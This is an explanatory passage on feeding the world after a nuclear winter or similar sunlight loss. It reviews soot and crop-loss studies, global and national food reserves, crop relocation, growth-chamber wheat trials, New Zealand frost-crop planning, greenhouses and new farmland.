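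Xia's team also assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, that farmers would keep growing the same crops on the same land, and that nobody would move cold-tolerant crops towards the Equator or build factories to make food. These assumptions make the death toll too high for a world that adapts. The team thought that moving crops and building food factories might save many lives if these measures were ready in time. It also did not subtract the people killed by the war itself.

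Other omissions make the estimated toll too low. The crop model left out killing frosts, the loss of pollinating insects, ultraviolet damage and shortages of irrigation water. It also treated winter wheat as spring wheat, though winter wheat would face colder weather. The team did not account for shortages of fuel and fertiliser either. In Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, Xia acknowledged the study's many simplifications. The figures are best read as estimates for a world in which each country keeps its own food and farms as before, not as a forecast of what people would do.

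### Other studies of the same wars

Jägermeyr and colleagues (2020) looked only at the 5 Tg war but used six crop models instead of one. Over five years, maize production fell by 13%, wheat by 11%, soybeans by 17% and rice by 3%. In the worst year, combined production of the four crops fell by 12%, about four times the largest drop in the modern record. Cold reduced harvests more than dimness or drought did, so losses were greatest in the United States, Europe and China, where they lasted 10 to 15 years. Reserves and trade could cover most of the gap in the first year, but not in later ones. By the fifth year, 71 countries with 1.3 billion people had lost more than a fifth of their maize and wheat.

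The six models together gave larger losses than the single model Xia's team later used, so Xia's figures for the smaller wars may be somewhat low.

Shi and colleagues (2025), at Pennsylvania State University, simulated maize at more than 38,000 places. Annual production fell by 7% in the mildest war and by 80% in the worst. Ultraviolet damage raised the worst loss to 87%, and they expected ultraviolet light to peak six to eight years after the war. Maize took 7 to 12 years to recover, depending on the war. In Existential Crunch, Jehn notes that the ultraviolet damage seems to matter only in the most severe wars. Some press reports on the study give the soot as 165 million tons. These are US short tons of 907 kg, so the amount is the same 150 Tg.

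Three teams with different crop models thus agree fairly well on what a given amount of soot would do. But all the models were built for today's light and warmer weather, and nobody has grown crops for years under a sky darkened by soot. Researchers at Pennsylvania State and ALLFED have begun to test plants in growth chambers. The studies also start with the soot already in the stratosphere, so their agreement is not evidence that it would get there.

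### The dispute over fires

Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, who expected most of the soot from a regional war to stay low, disagree with Robock and Toon chiefly about fuel. They assumed about 10 kg of fuel per square metre, reasoning that Indian and Pakistani cities are largely concrete and would not burn as wooden Hiroshima did. In a 2020 climate study by Wagman and colleagues, smoke from fires with that much fuel stayed low, rain removed it and the climate hardly changed. Fiercer fires sent more smoke higher and changed the climate progressively more.

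The National Academies committee criticized both soot estimates. Reisner's group treated all the carbon in the burning fuel as soot, which greatly overstates the amount. In its simulation with the most intense fires, 100 warheads produced 3.69 Tg of soot. With measured values for burning buildings, the same fires would have produced about 0.03 Tg, and the committee thought the effect on the climate would have been too small to detect. Toon's figure of 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel is also high, at more than 2.6 times the average measurement for buildings.

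In 2019, Los Alamos researchers simulated a much heavier fuel load, about 726 kg per square metre. This produced a firestorm with winds of nearly 180 metres per second, but only about a tenth of the fuel burned. Critics say the simulation ended too early, because smoke typically takes days to rise into the stratosphere and most of the fuel would have burned once air reached the middle of the fire. Robock's side adds that outsiders cannot easily get the Los Alamos data and code to repeat the calculation. The Los Alamos researchers accuse Robock's group of choosing pessimistic assumptions throughout.

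Most of the committee's corrections would lower the estimated amount of soot by assuming fewer warheads, fewer firestorms or less soot per kilogram of fuel. A few would instead keep more soot in the air. For example, smoke can lift itself, and the atmospheric model in several of Robock's studies clears air from parts of the stratosphere faster than measurements suggest. The committee did not estimate the combined effect of these corrections. It designed its four war scenarios as starting points for other researchers, and the National Academies report states that working out their consequences was beyond its scope. Its main recommendation was that US agencies fund a comparison in which many models simulate the same wars, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

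An estimate of 150 Tg of soot therefore looks high for a war fought with today's arsenals, but nobody has ruled out severe cooling after a large war, so planners have to allow for both possibilities. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, calculated the country's needs for several levels of soot and for a nuclear war with no winter.

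The United Nations has started its own assessment of the effects of nuclear war, the first of this breadth since 1988, according to the UN's *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The 21-member panel has not yet reported. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as still under way in early November, and the UN disarmament office's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* gives 2027 as the date for its report to the General Assembly.

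### Eruptions and asteroids

Nuclear war may be the most likely cause of a severe loss of sunlight. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on testing leaves for toxins, cites two models that put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance over a century would be about 63%. These estimates rest more on judgement than on data because no full-scale nuclear war has ever happened. Even if one did, it might not burn enough cities to cause a deep nuclear winter.

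Past eruptions provide a record of volcanic winters. The sulfate droplets from a large eruption do not heat up and rise as soot does, and they settle out within one to several years, so a volcanic winter is usually shorter than a nuclear winter would be.

The eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in April 1815 was the largest in recent centuries. It cooled the world by roughly half a degree on average, with much sharper cold in parts of Europe and North America in the summer of 1816. Crops failed in New England, and farmers sold animals they could no longer feed and ate fish they had thought unpalatable. The temperature change was smaller than in any of the six nuclear war scenarios that Xia's team studied. It still caused hunger on several continents, though the world then had little trade and no modern plant breeding.

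Eruptions of Tambora's size seem to occur once or twice in a thousand years, which makes the chance of one in any century about 10 to 20 per cent. The largest eruptions, such as Toba about 74,000 years ago, occur perhaps once in tens of thousands of years. Estimates of how much Toba cooled the climate differ widely. An eruption big enough to remove most of the world's harvest is therefore much less likely in any one lifetime than one that removes a few per cent of it.

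Asteroid impacts are rarer still. An asteroid about 1 km across, large enough to affect harvests worldwide, hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years. Astronomers have already found most near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none of those found is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago was about 10 km across, and about 75% of known species died out. Toon treats that impact as a more extreme version of the same physical process.

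### Bad weather and plant disease

Harvests can also fail without any loss of sunlight, if drought, heat or floods hit several major growing regions in the same year. So far, such losses have been small worldwide. Xia's team notes that a 7% fall in crop production would exceed any since the FAO's records began in 1961, and Jägermeyr's comparison implies that the largest fall was about 3%. Climate change makes larger losses more likely. In 2015, a British and American taskforce on extreme weather estimated that what was then a once-in-a-century shock would happen about once every thirty years by 2040.

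A weather shock that caused a 5–10% loss of food would reach the lower limit of what Wescombe and colleagues call a global catastrophic food failure only if the loss lasted several years. It usually would not last that long, because farmers can plant again the next season in ordinary sunlight.

Plant disease can last for years, but it tends to attack one crop or a few closely related ones. A potato disease caused the Irish famine of the 1840s, which killed about a million people, many of whom had little else to eat. In 1970 a disease destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop, but farmers soon had resistant seed again. Wheat, rice and maize are all grasses, but a disease that devastates one often does little harm to the others, and soybeans are not closely related to them. Farmers who lost one staple could therefore plant another, though they would face a poor year or two and a shortage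 of the right seed.

A deliberate attack could break this pattern, because an attacker might release several diseases at once or strike many regions together. No country has suffered a large-scale attack like that on its staple crops, so no record exists for estimating how often one might happen or how much it would destroy. Richards lists widespread biological warfare among the possible causes of a world agricultural disaster, but considers both it and nuclear winter unlikely to end all farming.

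## How long existing food reserves would last

Whatever the cause of the collapse, people would at first live on existing food: grain in silos, goods in warehouses and shops, and livestock. Writers on agricultural collapse usually say that this food would last the world six months or about nine months. García Martínez and colleagues give the six-month estimate, which they take from Denkenberger and Pearce's 2014 book. The nine-month estimate goes back to *The past and future of food stocks* (Laio, Ridolfi and D'Odorico, 2016), although that paper does not contain it.

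### Why the world estimates differ

Laio and colleagues estimated that existing food reserves would last about 175 days, slightly under six months. They divided the food the world held per person, which averaged 510,000 kcal between 1961 and 2011, by average daily consumption of 2,880 kcal. On the emergency ration of 2,100 kcal, the same food would last 243 days, or eight months. This is probably how Existential Crunch arrives at "approximately three-quarters of a year". *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer estimate of "just under a year". Most of the difference between these estimates comes from the ration they assume.

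Laio and colleagues' estimates of stocks are also uncertain. The FAO database they used records how much each country's stocks of a product rose or fell in a year, but not how much was in store. They added up the yearly changes and assumed that the store was empty in the year when the running total was lowest. For example, if stocks rose by 3 tonnes, fell by 5 and then rose by 4, the running totals would be 3, −2 and 2. Setting the lowest to zero gives stocks of 5, 0 and 4 tonnes. The true stocks would have been larger if the store was not empty that year. Errors in the yearly records also accumulate over five decades and could make the estimates too high or too low.

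Estimates also depend on which foods are counted. Laio and colleagues included 92 products, which they give as one reason their figure is higher than estimates based on grain alone. Carl Shulman made a grain-only estimate in a 2012 blog post, *What to eat during impact winter?* (Reflective Disequilibrium). Stocks were then about 22% of an annual harvest of 2,300 million tonnes, enough for 80 days at the normal rate of use. People ate only 46% of the grain directly, so Shulman reckoned that ending its use for feed and fuel might stretch the stocks to nearly half a year, assuming people still got the rest of their diet from other foods. If the world's 7 billion people had eaten nothing but this grain, it would have lasted about 120 days.

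World cereal stocks are somewhere above 900 million tonnes, and FAO expects a small surplus this season. The table repeats the calculation for today with a round figure of 950 million tonnes, at 3,500 kcal per kilogram, for 8.3 billion people. An error of 50 million tonnes would change how long the stocks last on the emergency ration by about ten days.

| How people use the 950 million tonnes | Days it would last |
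|---|---|
| All present uses continue, including feed and fuel | 117 |
| People eat all of it, 2,880 kcal a day, no waste | 139 |
| People eat all of it, 2,100 kcal a day, 33% wasted | 128 |
| People eat all of it, 2,100 kcal a day, 13% wasted | 166 |
| People eat all of it, 2,100 kcal a day, no waste | 191 |

Grain alone would last four to six months, depending on how people used it. Oils, sugar, beans, tubers, meat and the food in people's kitchens would add to that.

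### The time of year

FAO's stock figures measure what each country has left just before its new harvest, when its reserves are lowest. Because countries harvest at different times, they never all reach this low point at once. A country that harvests once a year and uses its grain at a steady rate has, on average, half a year's supply more than this minimum. For the whole world, half a year of cereal use is about 1,490 million tonnes, which would feed everyone for another 300 days. The true average surplus is lower, because many Asian farmers harvest rice two or three times a year, but even a third of 1,490 million tonnes would add more than three months.

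The usual estimate of about six months is closer to a worst case than to an average. But a single crop could run out sooner. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues report that wheat would last two to three months if production stopped at the seasonal low and people kept using it at the normal rate. In the nuclear winter simulations behind most food estimates, soot enters the air in mid-May, a bad month for the Northern Hemisphere because the previous year's stores are low and the new crops are still in the field.

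### Who holds the food

China stores far more grain than any other country. *U.S Wheat Associates Shares Winter 2021 Wheat Supply and Demand Outlook* (Oklahoma Farm Report, 2021) forecast that China would hold 159 million of the world's 313 million tonnes of wheat at the end of that season, and India 31 million. If China now holds half of all cereal stocks, as it was forecast to hold of wheat, that grain would feed its 1.4 billion people for about a year and a half. The other half would feed the remaining 6.9 billion people for less than four months.

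Richards compared food reserves in the ten most populous countries, counting stored crops and animal products but not livestock. Richards used FAO data on pre-harvest stocks for 2021 and assumed 2,100 kcal per person per day, 13% waste and no spoilage.

| Country | Months of stored food |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | 21 |
| China | 20 |
| United States | 18 |
| Russia | 9 |
| Mexico | 7 |
| Brazil | 6 |
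| India | 4 |
| Pakistan | 4 |
| Bangladesh | 4 |
| Nigeria | 3 |

If these ten countries pooled their food, it would last about eleven months, but more than half of it is in China. The gaps between regions are even wider. According to Laio and colleagues, Africa had about 250,000 kcal stored per person in 2011, enough for four months on the emergency ration, while Oceania had 2.4 million, enough for more than three years. Stocks have become more evenly spread over time. The best-stocked countries, home to a fifth of the world's people, held 70% of the food in 1961 and half in 2011.

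High world stocks may not reach the people who need them. Good (2026) reports in *Global Wheat Stocks Head for a Record as Black Sea Trade Faces Disruptions* that world wheat stocks are likely to be the largest ever at the end of the 2026/27 season. Part of the increase is grain that exporters around the Black Sea have had trouble shipping. In December, forecasters cut their estimate of Russian wheat exports by a million tonnes and raised their estimate of Russian stocks by the same amount. A catastrophe that halted trade would leave much more food stuck in exporting countries.

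### The American case

The most detailed estimate for any country is Richards's for the United States, in the thought experiment where all agriculture ends at once. It uses mostly 2021 data and assumes that Americans stop exporting food, stop using crops for animal feed and fuel, cut waste to 13%, and eat an average of 2,100 kcal a day. The country would have 21 to 22 months of food if agriculture ended in September and almost 70 months if it ended in December.

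The gap is large because maize and soybeans supply 78% of the calories in American crops, and farmers harvest both in the autumn. Monthly data exist for only six crops, so Richards held the others at their lowest level for the whole year. This makes the December figure conservative. The table gives the September stores by source.

| Source in September | Days it would feed the country | Days if nothing were wasted or spoiled |
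|---|---|---|
| Crops in store | 617 | 709 |
| Meat, dairy and other animal products in store | 24 | 32 |
| Livestock, if slaughtered | 44 | 165 |
| All sources together | 685 | 906 |

Grain keeps well, so the only stored crops lost are the 13% that people waste. Maize lasts nine or ten months in ordinary storage and more than ten years in very good conditions, and wheat can also last a decade. Fresh fruit and vegetables spoil fastest, but they make up only about 7% of the stored calories, and people could eat them first.

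Richards's estimate also ignores food in people's homes and the energy stored in their bodies. The average American adult weighs about 84 kg and could lose 30 kg before becoming underweight. If all of that were fat, it would hold as much energy as more than 100 days of rations. On the other hand, Richards assumed that the country would switch to strict rationing overnight, although people would waste a good deal of food before the government got organised. Richards treats these omissions as roughly cancelling out, without trying to measure either.

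A warning could help a great deal if it came shortly before a large harvest. If officials spotted the threat in September and the crops survived until farmers had brought in the autumn harvest, Americans would start rationing three months early and still have the new crop, so they would hold about 100 months of food in December. Three months' warning in March would add much less because there would be no large harvest to bring in.

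A diet of stored maize, soybeans and wheat would provide enough protein and fat, but too little of vitamins A, E, B5 and B12. Small amounts of other foods could supply most of what is missing. About 40 grams of beef a day provides enough B12, and American factories already make several hundred times as much B12 as the population would need. Vitamin A would be harder to supply, since the country's stored sweet potatoes would meet the need for about a month, and the livers of the slaughtered pigs, chickens and cattle for about four more.

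The September figure matters most, because Richards estimates that building factories to replace farming would take at least a year and a half to two years. The United States is unusually well stocked, so most countries' reserves would run out much sooner.

### Making reserves last longer

Redirecting crops to people would save the most food, since feed, fuel and other non-food uses take 45% of the world's crop calories. Once harvests had failed, people could eat all the stored grain themselves, which accounts for much of the difference between 117 and 191 days in the table of world cereal stocks. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues note that countries redirected feed to people in both World Wars and during the Great Chinese Famine.

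A country that could still grow some food could make its reserves last far longer by ending the use of crops for feed and fuel. Argentina illustrates this, although the example concerns harvests more than reserves. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that the country grows enough calories for about 600 million people, 13 times its population. Meat and biofuel production leave enough food, for Argentines and for export, to feed about 110 million. In a 150 Tg nuclear winter, Argentina could not feed its own people if those industries continued as usual, but without them it could feed almost four times its population.

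Crops grown for biofuel can serve as a food reserve that nobody has to store. The maize that the United States turns into ethanol in a year would feed all Americans for nearly two years. But American law, like the law in much of the world, requires fuel companies to use fixed amounts of biofuel even after a poor harvest. García Martínez and colleagues propose rules that would relax this requirement when food prices rose very high, and they call the crops this would release a "virtual stock". The idea best suits a partial loss of crops, because if 90% of the harvest failed, there would be little maize left to divert after the first year.

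Households and restaurants could also waste less. In the United States, restaurants account for about two-thirds of the food that consumers waste, so closing them would cut the total considerably. During the Second World War, British food waste fell to about 3%.

Slaughtering animals would help mainly by saving the grain they would otherwise eat. Shulman guessed that slaughtering the world's livestock might yield about a year's normal meat production, an amount of food comparable to the cereal stocks. That looks too high, because a year's meat, about 300 million tonnes at the time, would feed today's population for around six weeks at 2,500 kcal per kilogram.

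Collecting even that much would be difficult. At present rates, American slaughterhouses would need 60 days to kill all the country's chickens, 214 days for the pigs and almost three years for the cattle. If the animals starved within ten days, the slaughterhouses could save only about 3% of the meat, or three days of food for the country. Richards assumed that people would save more by freezing the animals whole with little processing, since American freezers have about twice the space needed. Richards got the 44 days in the table by assuming that people would save 90% of the chickens, half the pigs and a quarter of the cattle, but calls these percentages placeholders.

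In a nuclear winter some grass would still grow, so the slaughter could be slower. García Martínez and colleagues suggest stopping most breeding at once, moving cattle from feedlots to pasture, and killing the rest at a pace that slaughterhouses and cold stores could handle. They also recommend trials to see how quickly workers could switch between kinds of animal.

### Storing more food in advance

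Richards thinks larger food stocks could be one of the most important protections against an agricultural disaster, because they would give people more time to build other sources of food. Richards notes that stocks in the United States and elsewhere were once higher, and blames the decline on the growth of trade and just-in-time delivery. Laio and colleagues agree that grain reserves per person have fallen, but found no decline when they counted all 92 products they studied. By either measure, reserves per person have not grown.

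The main objection to storing more food, which Denkenberger raised for the Future of Life Institute, is that buying so much would raise food prices and harm the poorest people. This objection is strong against the five-year reserve that Denkenberger and Pearce had in mind, which would need about 9 billion tonnes of grain, or three years' harvests. It is weaker against a small reserve, because each extra month of food for the world would take about 150 million tonnes, or 5% of a year's harvest.

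The speed of buying matters as much as the amount. Doubling the world's cereal stocks over ten years would take about 95 million tonnes off the market each year, a little over 3% of what the world uses. An expert interviewed in Asterisk's *Feeding the World Without Sunlight* says that Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted 2 to 3% of the world's calories, and that this raised grain prices by 40 to 50%. Planned purchases would probably raise prices less than a sudden war, because farmers could respond by planting more, but the comparison makes Denkenberger's worry reasonable. The same interview also gives an argument for larger reserves, which is that a 2% loss of supply may hardly affect prices when stocks are high. So building a reserve would make food more expensive for a time but would then protect poor people from smaller shocks.

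Doubling the world's cereal stocks would be expensive but possible. At around $200 a tonne, a typical recent price for maize, the grain alone would cost about $190 billion. Governments would also have to build stores, keep the grain dry and regularly replace it before it spoiled, even though the disaster might never happen.

China has shown that a government can store grain on this scale. It had about 250 million tonnes of maize when it scrapped its stockpiling programme in 2016, according to a Reuters report quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Prepare for Nuclear Winter*. That would have fed the whole country for nearly ten months. But the government had not built the stockpile for a catastrophe, and it then encouraged farmers to grow soybeans instead. A consultant in Shanghai expected maize stocks to fall to a normal 40 to 50 million tonnes within three or four years. The person who quoted the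 report concluded that the hard part would be persuading governments to keep such a store on purpose.

Some governments have recently taken more interest in reserves, though on a much smaller scale. Norway began rebuilding its state grain reserve in 2024, aiming for about three months' supply. In October 2026, MacFarlane's *Food*, an article on the news site Cornwall Reports, described a call by 150 experts for a change in British policy to avert a global crisis they fear is coming. They want Cornwall to store huge quantities of food in purpose-built "buffer depots" like those of the Second World War, many of which stayed in use during the Cold War.

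A three-month grain reserve for Britain would be about 3.8 million tonnes. That is less than 1% of the cereals traded internationally each year, so Britain could buy it without much effect on world prices. If every country did the same, they would need about 450 million tonnes, nearly a year's trade. A three-month reserve would help a country through a blocked shipping route or a bad harvest elsewhere. In a nuclear winter lasting most of a decade, it would give the country some time to adapt.

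Food reserves could do much more to prevent extinction than to prevent famine. Feeding 5,000 people for ten years would take about 11,000 tonnes of grain, worth around $2 million, which is too little to noticeably affect world markets. The 950 million tonnes already in storage could feed about 430 million people for ten years, if it kept that long and nobody else ate any of it. Reflective Disequilibrium likewise concludes that existing food could keep a smaller population alive for much longer than a year, but warns that a nuclear war would also destroy some of the stores, kill essential workers and disrupt transport of the rest.

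## Growing food with less sunlight and warmth

In most countries, food reserves would run out long before a severe nuclear winter ended, so people would need new harvests while the sky was still dark. In *Expansion of cropland area during an abrupt sunlight reduction scenario*, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues cite simulations of a war that puts 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere. The centres of the northern continents cool by 25 to 30 °C and freeze hard for three years, while land in the tropics cools by 5 to 12 °C. Most plans for growing food outdoors in a nuclear winter therefore start in the tropics.

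### Moving crops towards the Equator

*A Transfer of Agricultural Practices from North to Equatorial Regions* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2025) says that equatorial regions would average around 15 °C at 150 Tg, and compares this with summer in the northern European parts of the Soviet Union, where farming worked. Rice and maize do badly in such cool weather, but potatoes, wheat and rapeseed can cope. Crop relocation means planting cold-tolerant crops like these on tropical farmland.

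Some of these crops, such as potatoes and certain beans, tolerate cool weather but not frost. Others, such as wheat, barley and sugar beet, also survive some frost. García Martínez and colleagues expect much of the tropics and subtropics to stay frost-free during the growing season even at 150 Tg, so farmers there could grow both kinds.

*Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) simulated six major crops with a global crop model called Mink. If farmers kept planting the same crops in the same places, calorie production in the worst year would fall by 23% with 16 Tg of soot, 53% with 47 Tg and 85% with 150 Tg. Xia's team found similar losses at 47 and 150 Tg with a different model.

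The researchers then modeled what would happen if farmers changed what they grew. With mild cooling, the best response was to plant more rice and maize, which produce a lot of calories where it is still warm enough. With severe cooling, farmers had to switch large areas to cold-tolerant crops such as rapeseed. At 150 Tg, relocating crops could raise food production from about 15% of normal to about 30%. Blouin and colleagues conclude that this could save billions of lives but would still leave widespread famine.

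Farmers would have to choose a crop before they knew how cold it would get. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the weather to be much less predictable than it is now and recommend planting several crops at once. They also suggest cheap protection against an unexpected frost, such as covering plants at night, watering them, or standing bottles of water among them to release heat. They favour crops that need little labour and tolerate mistakes, because most of the farmers would be growing them for the first time.

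A shortage of seed could slow the change. García Martínez and colleagues note that farmers might have to plant seed that people had stored to eat. A hectare of rapeseed takes about 5 kg of seed, so 100 million hectares would need 500,000 tonnes, less than 1% of a year's rapeseed harvest. The same area of wheat would need about 15 million tonnes, which the world could spare from its stores. Seed potatoes would be much harder to supply, because farmers plant about two tonnes of tubers per hectare. Planting 100 million hectares would take around half of the world's annual potato crop, and potatoes are bulky and rot.

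The seed must also be the right type. Many winter wheats form no grain unless the seedlings go through several weeks of cold, and some northern crops flower only when days are long, but days near the Equator last about twelve hours all year. Most of the suitable seed and the people who know how to grow it are in northern countries that could no longer farm. García Martínez and colleagues therefore think that relocation would need trade agreements under which northern countries supply seed, fertiliser and advice, and tropical countries supply land and labour. Large countries such as Brazil, Argentina and the United States could move some crops within their own borders. The review recommends trials to measure how quickly many farmers could switch to an unfamiliar crop and how switching would affect their yields.

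A simpler change is to keep the same crop but plant a variety that ripens sooner. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, the maize study from Pennsylvania State University by Shi, Montes and colleagues, found that matching varieties to the temperature raised production by about 10%. That is far less than relocating crops could add in a severe winter.

### The first test on living plants

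Until 2026, nobody had checked these models against staple crops grown in the light and temperature of a nuclear winter. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) did so by growing wheat, potatoes and canola (a type of rapeseed) in growth chambers, closed compartments with artificial light and controlled temperature.

One chamber simulated a tropical site in an extreme nuclear winter. It was kept at 18 to 20 °C, and the plants received 200 micromoles of usable light per square metre per second, about a tenth of what full midday sun provides. Wheat yielded the equivalent of 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the world average. That would feed about ten people per hectare at the emergency ration of 219 kg of grain per person a year. Wheat in pots short of water yielded about as much as the rest. Canola and potato yields appeared to match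 their world averages.

In the chamber that simulated a temperate site, the light ranged from 60 to 360 micromoles. The wheat stems there collapsed under their own weight, which farmers call lodging. The dim light may be the cause, because plants tend to grow tall and thin in it, and wheat in a brighter control chamber stayed upright. The researchers recovered 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would collect much less from a flattened crop. Canola in the same conditions stayed upright and yielded about as much as it did in brighter light.

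The crop models behind current famine estimates calculate growth from light, warmth, water and nutrients, but they don't account for stems bending or breaking. Blouin and colleagues conclude that these models may therefore overestimate how much cereal temperate countries could grow in a nuclear winter. This matters most for countries outside the tropics that expect to rely on their own wheat. It matters less for crop relocation, which relies on tropical land and, in the worst winters, on crops like rapeseed.

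The experiment was also very small. The tropical wheat result comes from six pots, and the canola and potato results come from one pot each. Yields in pots are an unreliable guide to yields in fields, because plants at the edge of a pot get extra light from the side. The chamber was also a few degrees warmer than the 15 °C that Turchin and Denkenberger give for the Equator, and it had no storms, frosts or pests. The results make it more credible that these crops can ripen in such dim light, but they give only a rough idea of how much the crops would yield.

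Frost, which Xia's model left out, is also hard to simulate. According to *Challenges in modelling the impact of frost and heat stress*, a widely used wheat model, APSIM, simulated the whole crop and then reduced the yield for each cold night around flowering. A night between 0 and −2 °C removed 20% of the remaining yield, and a colder one removed 90%. Two nights of the milder kind would therefore leave 64% of the harvest. This method is practical, but a small error in one night's simulated temperature could change the result from a harvest to a failure. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* also notes that few studies have looked at how crops respond to strong ultraviolet light in a cold, dim climate.

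### Frost-resistant crops in New Zealand

Not every country could move its crops somewhere warmer. Boyd and Wilson, who argue for island refuges, worked with Ben Payne on *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023), which asks how New Zealand could feed itself without any trade. They considered only crops that can survive frost, because the eruption of Tambora brought frosts in the middle of the growing season. Crops differ widely in how much cold they can take:

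| Temperature at which damage begins | Crops |
|---|---|
| 0 to −2 °C | Potato leaves, maize, French beans |
| −2 to −4 °C | Wheat and other cereals in ear, fruit blossom |
| −4 to −7 °C | Carrots, onions, sugar beet, cabbage, spring cereals |
| −7 to −10 °C | Winter barley, winter canola, winter field beans |
| −10 to −15 °C | Winter wheat |
| Below −15 °C | Winter rye |

The team used linear programming, a method for finding the best mix under fixed requirements. It looked for the smallest total area of land that would give each of 5.1 million people 8,686 kilojoules (about 2,080 kcal) and 81 grams of protein a day:

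minimise A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ

subject to A₁e₁ + … + Aₙeₙ ≥ E and A₁p₁ + … + Aₙpₙ ≥ P

Here A is the area of each crop, e and p are the energy and protein it produces per hectare, and E and P are the energy and protein needs of the whole population. With two requirements, the best solution never needs more than two crops, which in this case were wheat and carrots. Carrots produce more energy per hectare than wheat but little protein, so they take up only about 3% of the land.

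With the study's yields, this mix needs about 116,000 hectares in a normal climate and nearly 300,000 at 150 Tg, where yields are assumed to fall by 61%. New Zealand's present harvest of frost-resistant crops would fall 26% short of feeding the population even without a nuclear winter, and 71% short in the 150 Tg scenario. To close the larger gap, farmers would have to plant about three and a half times as much land with these crops as they do now.

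New Zealand has enough pasture for this, and its food exports normally contain 3.9 times as much energy as its people eat. But most of those exports are dairy products, which need diesel, fertiliser, daily milk collection and large factories. A drop of 3 °C would also delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury, the main grain region, by about 40 days, and grain might not ripen at all in Southland, further south.

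The growth chamber results, published three years later, make wheat look riskier. Sugar beet came second in the ranking and would need about 141,000 hectares in a normal climate, 22% more than wheat and carrots. It has no tall stem to fall over, so growing some of it could limit the losses if the wheat falls over, without using much more land.

### Plastic greenhouses

Greenhouses restore some of the lost warmth by letting in sunlight, which heats the air inside, and slowing the loss of that heat. Alvarado, Mill and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling of greenhouse crop production in low sunlight scenarios*, designed simple ones from timber, plastic film, gravel and steel nails. They found that nearly all crops could grow in these greenhouses in the tropics, although those that need long days would require some electric light.

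The speed of building greenhouses would depend on how fast factories could make the plastic film. On that basis, Alvarado and colleagues calculated that greenhouses could supply 36% of the world's food by the end of the first year and feed everyone after 30 months. García Martínez and colleagues estimated the first-year figure at about 30%.

Both figures imply building greenhouses far faster than anyone has tried. If a hectare of greenhouse fed 40 people, close to what the New Zealand study's wheat yields would allow in a normal climate, supplying 36% of the world's food would take about 75 million hectares. The world had 1.3 million in 2019. Film 0.2 mm thick weighs about 0.18 kg per square metre, so covering the ground area alone would take some 140 million tonnes, roughly a third of the plastic the world makes in a year.

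They would also add about $2.30 to the price of each kilogram of dry food, raising the retail price of rice by 160%. A person eating 600 grams a day would need an extra $1.38 a day, which hundreds of millions of people could not afford unless governments paid. The added cost is still about a hundredth of the extra cost of growing food under lamps.

García Martínez and colleagues raise two technical doubts. Snow, hail or strong wind could destroy such lightweight structures. The film also blocks some sunlight, and crops need light and warmth in balance, so a greenhouse that was warm but too dark might produce weak plants. Researchers could test this quite cheaply in growth chambers.

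### New farmland

If each hectare produced less, farmers could plant more hectares. Monteiro and colleagues used the Mink model to look for land outside present cropland where a hardy winter wheat would yield at least one tonne per hectare in a 150 Tg winter. They counted shrubland, barren land, grassland and forest no more than 30 years old, and found about 515 million hectares, equal to almost a third of the area the world now farms.

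They then estimated how many bulldozers, loaders and forestry machines exist, and how much land each could clear in an eight-hour day. The machines would clear grass and shrubs first, then the youngest forest. The result depends mainly on whether countries share their equipment.

| What countries do with their machines | Land cleared | Time taken | People fed after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share them worldwide | 515 million ha | 1 year | 39% |
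| Send extra machines to a few countries | 511 million ha | 7 years | 27% |
| Use only their own | 442 million ha | 7 years | 20% |

The summary of Monteiro and colleagues' 2024 study gives a lower range, 9 to 34% of the world's calories in the first year. Even 34% requires only about 1.4 tonnes of wheat per hectare, less than the tropical growth chamber produced. But the calculation assumes present levels of fertiliser and pesticide, and enough fuel and drivers to run the machines seven days a week. The new fields would also compete with relocated crops for the same seed.

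Farmers could grow food on some land without clearing it first. Cotton covers 33 million hectares, and coffee, tea, tobacco and rubber cover several million more. The United States pays farmers to leave about 9 million hectares unplanted, and they could plough that land at short notice. García Martínez and colleagues also consider growing food in the Sahara, which was fairly green in a past cold period, but they call this idea speculative.

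### Grazing animals and fish

The world has 4.3 billion cattle, sheep, goats and other ruminants, which can digest grass, straw and maize stalks. They need no scaling up, so they would provide food from the first day. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that milk from grass-fed cows could supply about 8.5% of the world's calories, or roughly 180 kcal per person per day.

That estimate depends on how well the cows cope with poor feed. Many dairy herds are Holsteins, which farmers have bred for high milk output and usually feed a lot of grain. Holsteins can live on good grass, but nobody knows how they would do for years on wheat straw, which has little protein. Adding urea, which factories make in large amounts, would supply some of the missing nitrogen. Jerseys may manage better, but replacing herds would take too long.

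Grass would also grow more slowly in the cold. The New Zealand study cites research in which a war that cooled the country by up to 3 °C cut pasture growth by 19 to 36% in the first year. However, cattle could eat collapsed wheat that machines could not harvest.

Fish and shellfish, both wild and farmed, now provide about 1.7% of the world's calories and 7% of its protein. In a nuclear winter with 150 Tg of soot, dimmer light would leave fish less plankton to eat, and in simulations the wild catch falls by up to 29%. Countries could reduce the loss by managing fisheries well beforehand, so that there are more fish to catch in an emergency.

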